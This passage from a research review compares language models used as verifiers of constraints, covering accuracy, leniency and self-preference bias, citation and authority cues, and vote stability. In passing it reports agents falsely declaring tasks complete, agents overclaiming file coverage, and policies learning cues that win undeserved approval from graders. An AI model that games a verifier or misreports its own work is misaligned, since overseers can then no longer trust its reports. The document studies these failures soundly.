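GPT-6.1-Sol is the newest of these models but not the most accurate. It catches nearly all violations, but it also rejects about one in six satisfied constraints. Dücker and colleagues rank verifiers by *F1*, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of violations caught with the share of rejections that are correct. Gemini 3.8 Flash has the highest F1 in Gandalf, at 0.895 from a single run, but GPT-5.4 is almost equal at 0.892.

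They also sorted the constraints by the kind of check. The next table gives the share of wrong verdicts, and every result uses Gemini 3 Flash. The last column gives the range across Gandalf and three other tools.

| What the verifier has to check | Gandalf | All four tools |
|---|---|---|
| A value matches the brief or source data | 4.8% | 4.8–11.8% |
| Required sections, files and columns are present | 4.9% | 4.9–13.6% |
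| A calculated figure is right | 7.0% | 7.0–19.3% |
| The work follows accounting conventions | 10.9% | 10.9–23.9% |
| A value agrees across sheets or files | 15.4% | 14.1–28.8% |
| Fonts, colours and layout meet the specification | 16.1% | 16.1–25.0% |

Recalculating a figure is easier than tracing one across several files. Being able to open the files does not solve the tracing problem, since two tools that cannot open them traced figures slightly better than Gandalf, which can.

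Access to evidence matters a great deal when a model checks an agent's work. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on 2,586 constraints from 100 tasks that a personal-assistant agent had carried out. The model reached an F1 of 0.96 with the researchers' own tool, Sauron, which let it search both the record of the agent's actions and the final state of the files and data. It scored 0.65 with a tool that showed it only the agent's final reply. Rejecting every constraint would have scored about 0.46. The lower score with the second tool makes sense, because a reply such as "Done, report updated" is poor evidence that the report has changed. Sanayei and colleagues tested their own product on their own data, so the difference between the tools may be smaller in other settings.

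Sauron disagreed with the human label in 65 cases. In 48 of them, it had read the constraint more strictly than the annotators. Usually it had rejected a constraint over its literal wording or a single subclause when the annotators thought the requirement was met overall. Only three of the 65 disagreements were about what the evidence showed. Sauron's instructions contribute to this strictness by telling the model to reject anything it cannot confirm. Still, when a strong model with full access to the evidence disagrees with people, the disagreement seems to be mostly about what a constraint means. Whether a strict reading counts as requirement expansion then depends on whose reading determines the label.

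Low-cost models that read the text once and have no tools are much less accurate, even when they are recent. Rao and Callison-Burch tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on two sets of yes/no constraints. Plain accuracy was 76–79% on students' chemistry answers and 70–80% on chatbot replies to health questions from HealthBench, a test set labelled by physicians.

Stronger models also disagree about health replies. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave different verdicts on 15.6% of 454 HealthBench constraints. The labels are yes/no, so one model must be wrong whenever the two disagree, and their average error rate across all 454 constraints is at least 7.8%.

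### Stricter prompts and shared calls

Peng and colleagues tested a strict and a lenient prompt with six models on a fifth of RuVerBench. The strict prompt, which might be expected to reduce partial satisfaction, allowed a yes only if the text explicitly and completely satisfied the constraint. The lenient prompt, which might be expected to reduce requirement expansion, accepted equivalent wording.

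On reports, neither the strict nor the lenient prompt changed any model's balanced accuracy by more than four points. On coding records, the strict prompt raised Qwen3.5-27B by 11.8 points and GPT-OSS-120B by 8.5 but lowered Kimi K2.6 by 9.2. The lenient prompt lowered five of the six models by 2.5 to 8.1 points. Peng and colleagues conclude that weaker models are more sensitive to the prompt. The two large gains fit this, but Kimi K2.6 was the strongest of the six on coding records, and its score changed more than GPT-OSS-120B's under the strict prompt. The coding sample had only about 170 constraints, perhaps 30 of them violated, so a few verdicts could change a score by several points. No wording was best for every model, so a developer would have to test the prompt with the model that will use it.

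Judging several constraints in one call saves money because the model reads the long text only once. On reports, this changed balanced accuracy by between −6.5 and +2.3 points. On coding records, every model lost accuracy once a call held four or five constraints. With four, Kimi K2.6 lost 31.3 points, DeepSeek V4 Flash lost 26.0 and GLM-5.1 lost 23.0. Kimi K2.6 scored 84.3% on the full set with one constraint per call, so a loss of that size would leave it near chance. Some of the loss may come from formatting errors, since answers that the software could not read received random labels, and longer answers leave more room for such errors.

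Pan and colleagues also found that judging several constraints in one call reduces accuracy. GPT-4.1 scored 82.2% when it judged one constraint at a time and 70.4% when it judged the whole list at once. The way they built the test set exaggerates this gap, because they kept only constraints on which the four models had disagreed when judging whole lists, and labelled the easy ones with the verdicts the same models gave when judging one at a time. Qwen2.5-32B, which took no part in the selection, is a fairer test, and its accuracy fell from 77.4% to 69.9%.

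Judging many constraints together can reduce accuracy much less when the verifier can go back to the evidence. Dücker and colleagues varied the number of constraints per Gandalf session from 4 to 64, and F1 stayed between 0.858 and 0.880, with the best result at 16. Going from 4 to 64 cut the cost of judging the whole test set from about $72 to $10. Gandalf can reopen a file for each constraint, whereas the models in the other two studies had to answer the whole batch in a single response. This probably explains much of the difference, although the texts and models differed too.

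### Sending countable constraints to code

Some constraints don't need a model's judgement at all, but somebody has to recognise them and write the check. Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, automate this with a system called NSVIF. The text about the pond and the fox, which had to have exactly two sentences, no letter "e" and correct grammar, can illustrate the steps:

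1. A language model splits the instruction into three constraints and writes a logical formula for how they combine. Here all three must hold, but a formula can also contain "or", "not" and "if".
2. The model sorts the constraints. The number of sentences and the missing letter are *logic* constraints, which code can check. Su and colleagues call constraints that need a reader *semantic*, and grammar would probably go there.
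3. For each logic constraint, the model writes a short Python program. For each semantic one, it writes a question for a language model. If a program crashes, the model gets three attempts by default to repair it, and after that a language model judges the constraint instead.
4. Z3, a program that solves logical formulas, combines the results. Yes, no and yes give an overall no, and the output names the letter "e" as the constraint that failed.

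Su and colleagues tested this approach on 820 pairs of instructions and texts. In 391 of the pairs, the text satisfied the whole instruction. They compared the approach with a single verdict on the whole instruction, and with a version that splits the instruction but has a language model judge every part. The rates below are calculated from their error counts with GPT-4.1.

| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
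|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict on the whole instruction | 99.5% | 19.1% | 59.3% |
| Split, with a model judging every part | 87.5% | 81.1% | 84.3% |
| Split, with code for logic constraints (NSVIF) | 95.4% | 94.6% | 95.0% |

Splitting the instruction and combining the results by formula produces most of the improvement, 25 points, and code adds almost 11 more. Code helps because GPT-4.1 tends to estimate the number of words in a text instead of counting them.

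The translation into code can fail at each step. GPT-4o missed part of a constraint that said to ignore certain lines when counting words, so the program counted the wrong text. An error like this is hard to notice, because the program runs normally and returns a definite answer. GPT-4o-mini identified all the constraints in 734 of the 820 instructions but put at least one in the wrong group in 508. It treated the topic of a text as a logic constraint, for example, and wrote a program that looked for the word "education". With this model, NSVIF did worse than a single verdict, with an F1 of 0.37 against 0.67. (F1 here treats satisfied instructions as the class to detect.)

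With GPT-4.1, all 23 false acceptances occurred because the model altered the text while passing it to the checking program, which then correctly approved the altered version. Having ordinary software pass on the original should prevent this. Of the 18 false rejections, twelve came from wrong verdicts on semantic constraints, and four from failed programs followed by a wrong verdict from the model that took over. In one of the other two cases the system invented a constraint, and in the other it altered the text.

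These results probably overstate how much code would help with an ordinary rubric. Every instruction in the test contains at least one logic constraint, and the only semantic constraints are tone and topic, which Su and colleagues chose because people disagree about them least. A rubric for a legal argument or a press release may contain almost nothing that code could count.

The models in this test also date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may need less help with simple comparisons. Sauron normally uses code to check exact claims, such as whether a stored savings goal is $20,000. When Sanayei and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol check those claims instead, F1 did not change, though such claims were fairly rare in their sample. Comparing two values is easier than counting the words in a long text, and Sauron could still run Python for calculations.

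## Systematic leaning towards acceptance and other biases

A verifier can make mistakes without being biased. Suppose it estimates the probability that each constraint is satisfied and answers yes above some cut-off. Lowering the cut-off makes the verifier more lenient, with more false acceptances and fewer false rejections, and raising it makes the verifier stricter. Many papers call general leniency a bias too. In the narrower sense, a *bias* is a tendency for errors to depend on something other than whether the constraint is satisfied. For example, a verifier that accepts 20% of violations in plain text and 40% in text with citations is biased towards citations. Moving the cut-off changes both rates but doesn't remove the effect of the citations.

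The two can be hard to separate. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), verifiers at their default cut-off accepted 62–87% of all answers to factual questions and 18–55% of the wrong ones. To accept only 35% of answers, the Qwen, Mistral and Gemma verifiers needed cut-offs between 0.97 and 0.998, and most of the answers they then rejected were ones they had rated as probably correct. A stricter cut-off also rejected right answers more often when the verifier couldn't answer the question itself. In one comparison, the verifier could answer the question in 96% of the cases where it accepted a right answer, but in only 81% of those where it rejected one.

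### Feedback on 366 student programs

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) measured how much language models lean towards acceptance. Fourteen models wrote comments on 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students. In one sample exercise, a student tries to swap two variables with "x, y = x, y", which changes nothing; the correct line is "x, y = y, x". Each model then judged whether the comments from all 14 were valid. A comment is invalid if it gives wrong advice or refers to code that isn't in the program. People labelled the comments from six of the models.

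Most models accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. This is hard to see from accuracy alone because only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid. A verifier that accepted 96% of the valid comments and rejected 25% of the invalid ones would be right on 90.7% of all comments, compared with 92.5% if it approved everything.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least lenient, with a sensitivity of 83.8% and a specificity of 53.5%. Its balanced accuracy was about 69%, compared with 60.5% for a verifier with 96% sensitivity and 25% specificity, so it was also better at telling valid comments from invalid ones.

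Jain and colleagues compared several methods for estimating the share of each model's comments that was valid, judging each method by its largest error on the models with human labels.

| Method | Largest error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Worst single verifier | 17.6 |
| Majority of 14 | 14.8 |
| Majority of 14, after repairing missing verdicts | 4.8 |
| Veto by any four of the 14, after the same repair | 2.8 |
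| Regression, with human labels for five models | 1.2 |

The majority vote did badly at first because 9.7% of the verdicts were missing, mostly due to formatting problems. The veto marks a comment as invalid if at least four models reject it. This raised specificity from 19.2% under majority voting to 30.9%, with a sensitivity of 95.5%. The veto still accepts 69% of invalid comments, but its errors nearly cancel out in the estimated share of valid comments. If 93% of comments are valid, it wrongly rejects 4.2% of all comments and wrongly accepts 4.8%. More than a quarter of the invalid comments were not rejected by any of the 14 models, so no voting rule could have caught them.

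The regression estimates each verifier's error rates and corrects for them. If g is the true share of valid comments, the expected share of "valid" verdicts is

P(valid verdict) = g × sensitivity + (1 − g) × (1 − specificity)

With g at 90%, a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 25%, this gives an acceptance rate of 93.9%. Jain and colleagues fitted 14 shares and 28 error rates to the 196 observed acceptance rates, using the human labels to anchor the fit. Without labels, the largest error was 15.8 points. Labels for one model made the regression about as good as the veto, and labels for five reduced the largest error to 1.2 points. The method corrects the overall share but not individual verdicts, and it assumes that a verifier has the same error rates whichever model wrote the comment. That assumption is doubtful if verifiers favour their own text.

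### An earlier model of leniency

Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, had already described leniency with two probabilities. They had 11 language models judge answers to 400 trivia questions against reference answers. In their model, a verifier gives the correct verdict with probability P_c. In the remaining cases it answers "correct" with probability P_+, whatever the truth. It follows that

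sensitivity = P_c + (1 − P_c) × P_+

specificity = P_c + (1 − P_c) × (1 − P_+)

Adding these and subtracting one gives P_c, so P_c equals Youden's J and measures how well the verifier tells right answers from wrong ones. P_+ measures how far it leans towards acceptance when it cannot tell them apart, with 0.5 as neutral. GPT-4 Turbo had a P_c of 0.87 and a P_+ of 0.69, and Llama 2 70B had 0.66 and 0.99. Of the eight models with published values, only JudgeLM 7B leaned towards rejection, with a P_+ of 0.19. A verifier that accepted 96% of right answers and rejected 25% of wrong ones, as in the programming study, would have a P_c of 0.21 and a P_+ of 0.95.

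The model treats every wrong answer as equally likely to be accepted, but Thakur and colleagues' own verifiers accepted some kinds of wrong answer more often than others. GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98.3% of the answers that named a wrong person or thing, but only 33.9% of those that were too vague. One such vague answer listed the Tudor monarchs as "Henry VII, Henry VIII, Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth", without saying which Edward, Mary or Elizabeth.

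### Why verifiers might lean towards acceptance

One possible explanation for the leaning towards acceptance is that models learn to agree with users. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) notes that training on human feedback can reward such agreement. This tendency may carry over to approving whatever text the model judges.

The lean towards acceptance could also come from having learned that most constraints are satisfied. If 92.5% of constraints are satisfied, the odds that any given one is satisfied are about 12 to 1. To be right as often as possible, a verifier should then answer no only when the evidence is more than about 12 times as likely if the constraint is violated as if it is satisfied. When the evidence is weak, it should almost always answer yes.

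Or the verifier may find something that seems to satisfy the constraint and not search for a violation.

These explanations predict different results when the texts and constraints stay the same and only the prompt changes:

| Explanation | Change to the prompt | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement-seeking | Present the text as the user's own work or as a rival's | More acceptances for the user's work |
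| Satisfied constraints are common | Say that most constraints in this set fail | Fewer false acceptances, more false rejections |
| Failure to search | Point to the passage that decides the question | Fewer false acceptances, no more false rejections |

The available evidence is indirect. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models lean strongly towards yes and others strongly towards no. It also cites a study by Braun (2025) in which models leaned towards "No" on questions in English. This suggests that agreement-seeking isn't a general habit of saying yes, since most models would then show that habit on any yes/no question. But it doesn't rule out a habit of approving work. Jain and colleagues' verifiers chose between "valid" and "invalid", so they could approve a comment without saying yes.

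The share of satisfied constraints in a test doesn't explain the lean towards acceptance either. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng et al., 2026) tested 27 models as verifiers on 1,019 recordings of AI agents using computers and phones. The agents had failed in 57% of the recordings, yet the models accepted failed runs far more often than they rejected successful ones. The models might still have learned from earlier data to expect success.

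These verifiers also relied more on the agent's own account than on the screenshots, and were easily misled when an agent wrongly declared its task complete. This fits a failure to search. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tests this more directly. Its verifiers checked whether documents were up to date and had a record to consult alongside the texts. When the record had a gap, they missed problems that they had caught from the texts alone. Gemini and GPT-5.5 caught most or all of these problems again when they were warned that the record was incomplete or when it was given less authority. Claude recovered seven of eight, too few for a statistically significant result. False alarms also returned, but only to about the level seen without a record. They might have risen further if the verifiers had just become stricter, so the verifiers had probably gone back to the texts.

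Failure to search can't explain every false acceptance. Some seem to occur because the verifier examines the relevant text but doesn't recognise the violation. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a verifier that found code that destroyed information about errors, described the code accurately, and classed it as a safety feature. In Jain and colleagues' study, specificity was low even though the prompt told the models to identify the student's mistakes before judging the comments.

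### Verifiers that reject too much

Some verifiers lean towards rejection instead. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifiers used in training, reports that AceMath-7B-RM, a specialised mathematics model, accepted 2.0% of incorrect responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. GPT-6.1-Sol was also strict on the investment-banking files. In RuVerBench, strictness varied with the domain as well as the model.

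In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a verifier graded answers to legal questions against official answers. The paper's published counts give a sensitivity of 85.0% and a specificity of 96.8%. The verifier sometimes rejected answers that people accepted, when those answers were consistent with the facts but not specific enough. GPT-4 Turbo did the opposite on the trivia questions, usually accepting vague answers that people rejected. So whether a verifier seems lenient or strict may depend partly on how much detail the people who set the reference labels expect.

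A single verifier can also err in both directions. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated one-sentence interpretations of interviews with mathematics teachers. One interpretation said that an interviewer was astonished, based on the words "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot". People gave it 4.89 out of 5 on average, but Claude's score for faithfulness was equivalent to 2, because the interpretation added something the speaker hadn't explicitly stated. Another interpretation said that a teacher was describing extensive experience, although the excerpt was little more than "for math teacher. Yeah, okay". People gave it 2.22 and Claude gave it the maximum. These are selected cases of large disagreement, but they fit the narrow definition of bias, since the errors depended on how closely the wording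 matched. No cut-off could correct both errors, because Claude scored the weak interpretation higher than the good one.

### Preference for the verifier's own text

To show that a verifier favours its own texts, a study has to rule out that those texts are better and that the verifier is equally lenient with all texts. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, did this with constraints that a program can check. They took only the constraints that a text had failed, and divided the verifier's false acceptance rate on its own texts by its average rate on texts from unrelated models. A verifier that wrongly accepts 30% of the failed constraints in its own texts and 20% of those in the other models' texts has a ratio of 1.5. A ratio of 1 means that it is equally lenient with both.

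On coding problems, where each constraint was a test the code had to pass, GPT-5 had a ratio of about 20 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet had 1.8. GPT-5 was still right on 97% of these constraints, so its high ratio doesn't mean it made many errors. Its failures might also have been subtler than those of weaker models, and so harder to spot. But when Pombal and colleagues grouped the code by how hard it was to judge, GPT-5's ratio stayed above 7 in the three harder groups. GPT-OSS-120B's ratio fell from 6.0 to 1.1 in the hardest group, so difficulty may explain much of its apparent preference there.

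The effect was much weaker on IFEval, whose instructions a program can check. Eleven of the 12 verifiers had ratios above 1, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. On HealthBench's health replies, GPT-5 raised its own score by about 4.6 points out of 100, after correction for its general leniency. Two Llama models were less likely to accept their own failures than other models' failures. The HealthBench reference labels came from a vote among five models, so these results measure how a verifier differs from other models, not from physicians.

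Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, found self-preference in newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Eight models answered 620 questions from physicians, and each then ranked all eight answers without knowing which model had written each one. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models ranked it. All eight favoured their own answers, with or without a rubric. Revealing which model wrote each answer slightly weakened the effect, so hiding this information does not remove it. However, the study had no independent correct ranking, and a model may simply value the same qualities in an answer when it judges as when it writes.

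### Style and stated authority

Researchers test whether style or claimed authority affects a verdict by adding a cue that has no bearing on the correct answer. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, did this with comparisons of two responses. They added fake citations, padding, claims that most people preferred one response, or the name of a famous model, and rewrote responses in an emotional tone. They put citations and padding on the better response as well as the worse one, because a fake citation could bias a verifier for or against a response.

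Some verdicts change when the same prompt is sent twice, so Lukassen and colleagues subtracted the rate of those changes from each effect they measured. If a citation changes 12% of verdicts and repeating the prompt changes 4%, the effect is 8 percentage points. They counted a bias only when the lower end of the effect's 95% interval was above 5 points.

The tests covered seven language models and eight *typed decision models*, which return a probability for each allowed answer without writing any text. All eight typed decision models were biased in at least three of the 12 tests. Rewriting the better response in an emotional tone lowered a typical typed decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. The 2026 language models were less biased, and their verdicts hardly changed when the order of the responses was swapped. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026)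 also found that padding biases stronger models less. Adding a generic, harmless passage produced a bias rate of 54.7% in the small Qwen3-1.7B and about 13% in the MiniMax models.

Evidence on single statements is closer to the verifier's task. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (2026) varied separately whether a claim was true and whether its citation was real. Every model tested produced more false output when a citation was added, whether real or fabricated. The effect was strongest when a fabricated citation accompanied a true claim, which a bias towards acceptance alone would not explain. A model might, for instance, recognise that the source is fake and wrongly reject the claim.

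A verifier's written reasons may not reveal such an influence. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), models preferred responses labelled as written in 2025 to those labelled as written in 1950, and responses labelled as human to those labelled as machine-written, but never mentioned the labels in their justifications. A developer can find this kind of bias by changing the label and comparing verdicts. In training, a policy can also learn to produce cues that earn undeserved approval.

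### Stored knowledge against the supplied context

Suppose a reading exercise uses a story in which Sydney is the capital of Australia. The statement "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is false in the world but true in the story, so the correct verdict is yes. A verifier that relies on what it learned in training would answer no. Taking the supplied context as a reference answer gives four cases:

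| Reference | Answer to judge | Correct verdict | Verdict from stored knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Canberra | Yes | Yes |
| Canberra | Sydney | No | No |
| Sydney | Sydney | Yes | No |
| Sydney | Canberra | No | Yes |

A verifier that ignored the reference would be right in both Canberra rows and wrong in both Sydney rows. An ordinary test uses true references, so it would not reveal this problem.

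In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) ran this test on 13 models with four sets of questions. On science questions, replacing the reference with an unrelated answer of the same type lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 98.5% to 49.8%, but GPT-5's only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Across models, the drop was especially large when the answer matched the false reference, as in the third row, so this bias often produces false rejections.

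A control by Lee, Hwang and colleagues supports the explanation that stored knowledge causes the gap in accuracy. For questions where a model's own answer differed from the original reference, they used the model's answer as the new reference. The gap almost disappeared, so the models could follow a changed reference when it matched their own answers. The gap was also larger for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly.

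Prompting helped only partly. An explicit instruction reduced GPT-4o's gap on the science questions from 48.7 to 34.1 points, but asking for step-by-step reasoning widened it to 66.2. With plausible false references, step-by-step reasoning narrowed the gap from 22.0 to 17.8 points. Models trained to reason did better. The reasoning version of Qwen3-30B lost 13.8 points with unrelated references, while the ordinary version lost 49.3. Larger models were not consistently better, but GPT-5's small losses show that the problem is not inherent in using a language model as a verifier.

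*Task Matters* (2025) warns that stronger models could make the problem worse, but its evidence about GPT-5.2 comes from tasks that require stored knowledge, not from grading. GPT-5's results with swapped references are therefore more direct evidence.

The problem also extends beyond reference answers. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026), most verifiers kept most of their safety verdicts when they received new context. They changed more verdicts on unfamiliar material, as estimated by how often its words appear in a large collection of web text. When a constraint depends on an unusual local rule, developers should therefore include test cases where the rule and common knowledge lead to different verdicts.

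## Random variation in verdicts, and what voting removes

A verifier can give different verdicts on the same question. Language models usually sample each token from the probabilities they compute, and a setting called *temperature* controls how random the sampling is. At temperature 0 the model should always choose the most probable token, and at 1 it samples from the unadjusted probabilities. Many developers ask the question several times and take the majority verdict, which helps only with errors that vary between calls.

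### Errors that vary and errors that stay

Suppose that a text violates a constraint and that a verifier wrongly answers yes with probability p on each call. Counting yes as 1 and no as 0, the right answer is 0, and the average of k verdicts has an expected squared error of

p² + p(1 − p)/k

The term p(1 − p)/k comes from variation between calls and shrinks as k grows. The term p² comes from the verifier's consistent tendency towards the wrong answer and does not depend on k. If p is 0.2, nine calls reduce the error from 0.20 to 0.06. If p is 0.9, they reduce it only from 0.90 to 0.82, and more calls cannot reduce it below 0.81.

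A majority vote makes the verifier's more likely verdict even more likely. If a single call has a 20% chance of being wrong, the majority of nine calls is wrong about 2% of the time. If a single call has a 90% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong 99.9% of the time, so voting removes nearly all the right answers the verifier would have given by luck.

A test set contains both kinds of constraint. The next table shows how many correct verdicts to expect from a hypothetical verifier judging 1,000 constraints.

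| Constraints | Chance that one verdict is right | One call | Majority of three | Very many calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 880 | 100% | 880 | 880 | 880 |
| 40 | 80% | 32 | 35.8 | 40 |
| 10 | 30% | 3 | 2.2 | 0 |
| 70 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | | 915 | 918 | 920 |

Unlimited voting raises accuracy from 91.5% to 92.0%. It corrects eight errors and introduces three, but does not correct the verdicts on the 70 constraints that the verifier always gets wrong.

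*Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) points out that repeated calls may agree because a model reliably solves an item or because it reliably makes the same mistake. Single-call accuracy therefore doesn't determine how much voting helps. A verifier with an 80% chance of being right on every constraint would be 11.5 points less accurate than the one in the table on a single call, but more accurate with five votes (94.2% against 91.9%). The paper reports such a reversal between real models.

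### Repeating and rewording on MCJudgeBench

Lee and colleagues designed MCJudgeBench, which includes the text about the pond and the fox, to measure accuracy and stability. A small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, wrote the 141 responses, because stronger models would have broken too few constraints. People labelled 555 of the 653 constraints "yes", 65 "no" and 33 "partial". Three annotators independently labelled a tenth of the instructions and agreed closely (Fleiss' kappa 0.88).

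To measure *repeat inconsistency*, Lee and colleagues sent each verifier the same prompt five times at temperature 1. To measure *rewording inconsistency*, they set the temperature to 0 and changed either the prompt or the response. The prompt changes reordered the constraints or the sections, or reformatted the constraints. For the responses, a language model drafted 282 paraphrases and rearrangements, and people kept the 201 that left every label unchanged. One variant of the fox text swaps its two sentences. Another begins "Sunlight shimmers on a tranquil pond", so the first sentence, like the second, now breaks the rule against the letter "e", but the label for that rule is still no.

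The last four columns of the table give the percentage of verdicts that changed. "Two runs" is the disagreement between two runs, averaged over all pairs of the five runs. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for yes, no and partial, so rare labels count as much as common ones.

| Model | Reasoning | Accuracy (%) | Macro-F1 | Any of five runs | Two runs | Prompt reworded | Response reworded |
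|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 77.5 | 0.592 | 9.5 | 4.5 | 9.0 | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 80.9 | 0.616 | 14.7 | 7.4 | 8.6 | 7.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Off | 82.1 | 0.607 | 5.7 | 2.6 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | On | 82.8 | 0.637 | 5.2 | 2.5 | 6.2 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Off | 82.2 | 0.585 | 2.9 | 1.6 | 5.7 | 4.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | On | 84.8 | 0.603 | 14.1 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
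| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Off | 85.5 | 0.518 | 7.4 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 3.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | On | 83.6 | 0.569 | 14.8 | 7.7 | 6.7 | 7.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | On | 85.8 | 0.598 | 6.6 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Off | 85.3 | 0.529 | 24.2 | 12.8 | 6.3 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | None | 77.0 | 0.441 | 35.4 | 18.1 | 10.5 | 4.5 |

Always answering yes would give a higher accuracy than eight of the eleven rows, but a macro-F1 of only 0.31.

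Reasoning raised macro-F1 for all four models that Lee and colleagues tested with and without it. It also made three of them less repeatable. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the share of verdicts that changed at least once in five runs rose from 2.9% to 14.1%. Lee and colleagues suggest that reasoning changes how a model resolves borderline constraints, which fits both results. A model that answers immediately may give a borderline constraint the more common verdict, yes, every time. A model that reasons first is more likely to notice a fault, but chance can affect every word of its reasoning, and therefore whether it notices the fault or judges it serious enough to answer no. Claude Sonnet 4.6 became slightly more repeatable with reasoning, so reasoning doesn't always add variation.

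The models did far worse on "partial" than on any other label. Most of them labelled more of the partly satisfied constraints "yes" than "partial", the same error that Peng and colleagues called partial satisfaction. The label borders both "yes" and "no", and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases are hard for people too. The rarity of "partial" also lowers its F1. Suppose a verifier recognises half of the 33 partial constraints and wrongly marks 5% of the 555 satisfied ones as partial. It would then give about 17 right partial verdicts and 28 wrong ones, for an F1 of roughly 0.43.

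For the GPT, Claude and Gemini models, the exact wording of a response seems to affect verdicts at least as much as chance does. In six of the nine rows that Lee and colleagues report for these models, rewording the response changed more verdicts than repeating the question, when repetition is measured by the disagreement between two runs. This was true even though the rewording tests ran at temperature 0. Lee and colleagues conclude that rewording generally changes fewer verdicts than repetition, but their main measure of repetition counts a constraint if any of five runs differs, whereas they compare each rewording with a single reference run.

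Rewording a prompt corrects some errors and causes others. In most rows, 40–60% of the verdicts whose correctness changed with the wording went from right to wrong, and the rest went from wrong to right. An error that persists when a prompt is repeated may therefore disappear when it is reworded, so voting across wordings could remove errors that voting across repeated calls cannot. The evidence that this improves accuracy is weak so far. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) tested four models on legal documents. On 30 items, a majority vote of three identical calls changed accuracy by between −0.40 and +0.41 points, while a majority vote of three calls made under different conditions raised it by 0.19 to 1.11 points. On 93 other items, voting across conditions lowered accuracy for at least two of the models.

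### Legal questions at temperature zero

Setting the temperature to 0 does not make verdicts fully repeatable. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested this on 500 US federal appeals court decisions in which one judge had dissented. OpenAI's o1 model condensed each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, and changed the names. Three other models then judged each case 20 times at temperature 0, reasoning step by step about which party should win.

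Claude 3.5 changed its answer at least once on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. The companies don't publish enough about their systems to establish the cause, but Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest several possibilities. Computers round the results of additions, so the order of the additions can change the last digits. For example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 can give 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Different servers, or the same servers under different loads, may add in a different order. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reasoning builds on that token.

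The instability depended more on the model than on the question. Only 24 questions were unstable for all three models, compared with about 12 expected if each model's instability were independent of the others'. A legal expert who read pairs of opposite answers found no unsound analysis in them. The answers differed in the weight they gave to the same arguments, as the judges had.

Stability also did little to improve accuracy. Claude 3.5 was by far the most stable of the three models, but it agreed with the court only 52.9% of the time, compared with 53.9% for GPT-4o. These models date from 2024 and the questions were chosen to be difficult, so the percentages are weak evidence of how accurately a current verifier would judge a clear constraint.

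More recent results vary widely. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 judge 774 cases in which an agent had not covered all its files, deciding whether the agent had admitted this, left it out or claimed otherwise. All eight runs agreed in 91.1% of cases, and a single verdict matched the majority 97.7% of the time. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a single verdict matched the majority of 50 runs only 86.6% of the time, and reaching 95% took 11 runs. Rao and Callison-Burch ran GPT-5.6 Luna, whose temperature is fixed at 1, twice on 82 criteria with graded scales and got the same verdict both times on 71.

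### Repeatable verdicts that are wrong

A verifier that always answers yes is perfectly repeatable, so repeatability cannot show that verdicts are right. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) document this problem in *Reliability without Validity*, using about 541,000 judgements from 21 models at temperature 0, with reasoning suppressed where possible. The models compared two responses, so one clear sign of a bad verdict is preferring a response because it comes first or second.

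Retest reliability is Krippendorff's alpha across three to five runs, where 1 means identical verdicts. Position bias is the distance between 50% and the share of comparisons that one position wins when both orders appear equally often. The last column gives Cohen's kappa between the verdicts and the reference labels on JudgeBench, a harder test set whose labels record which response is objectively correct.

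| Model | Retest reliability | Position bias | Kappa on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 0.038 | 0.84 |
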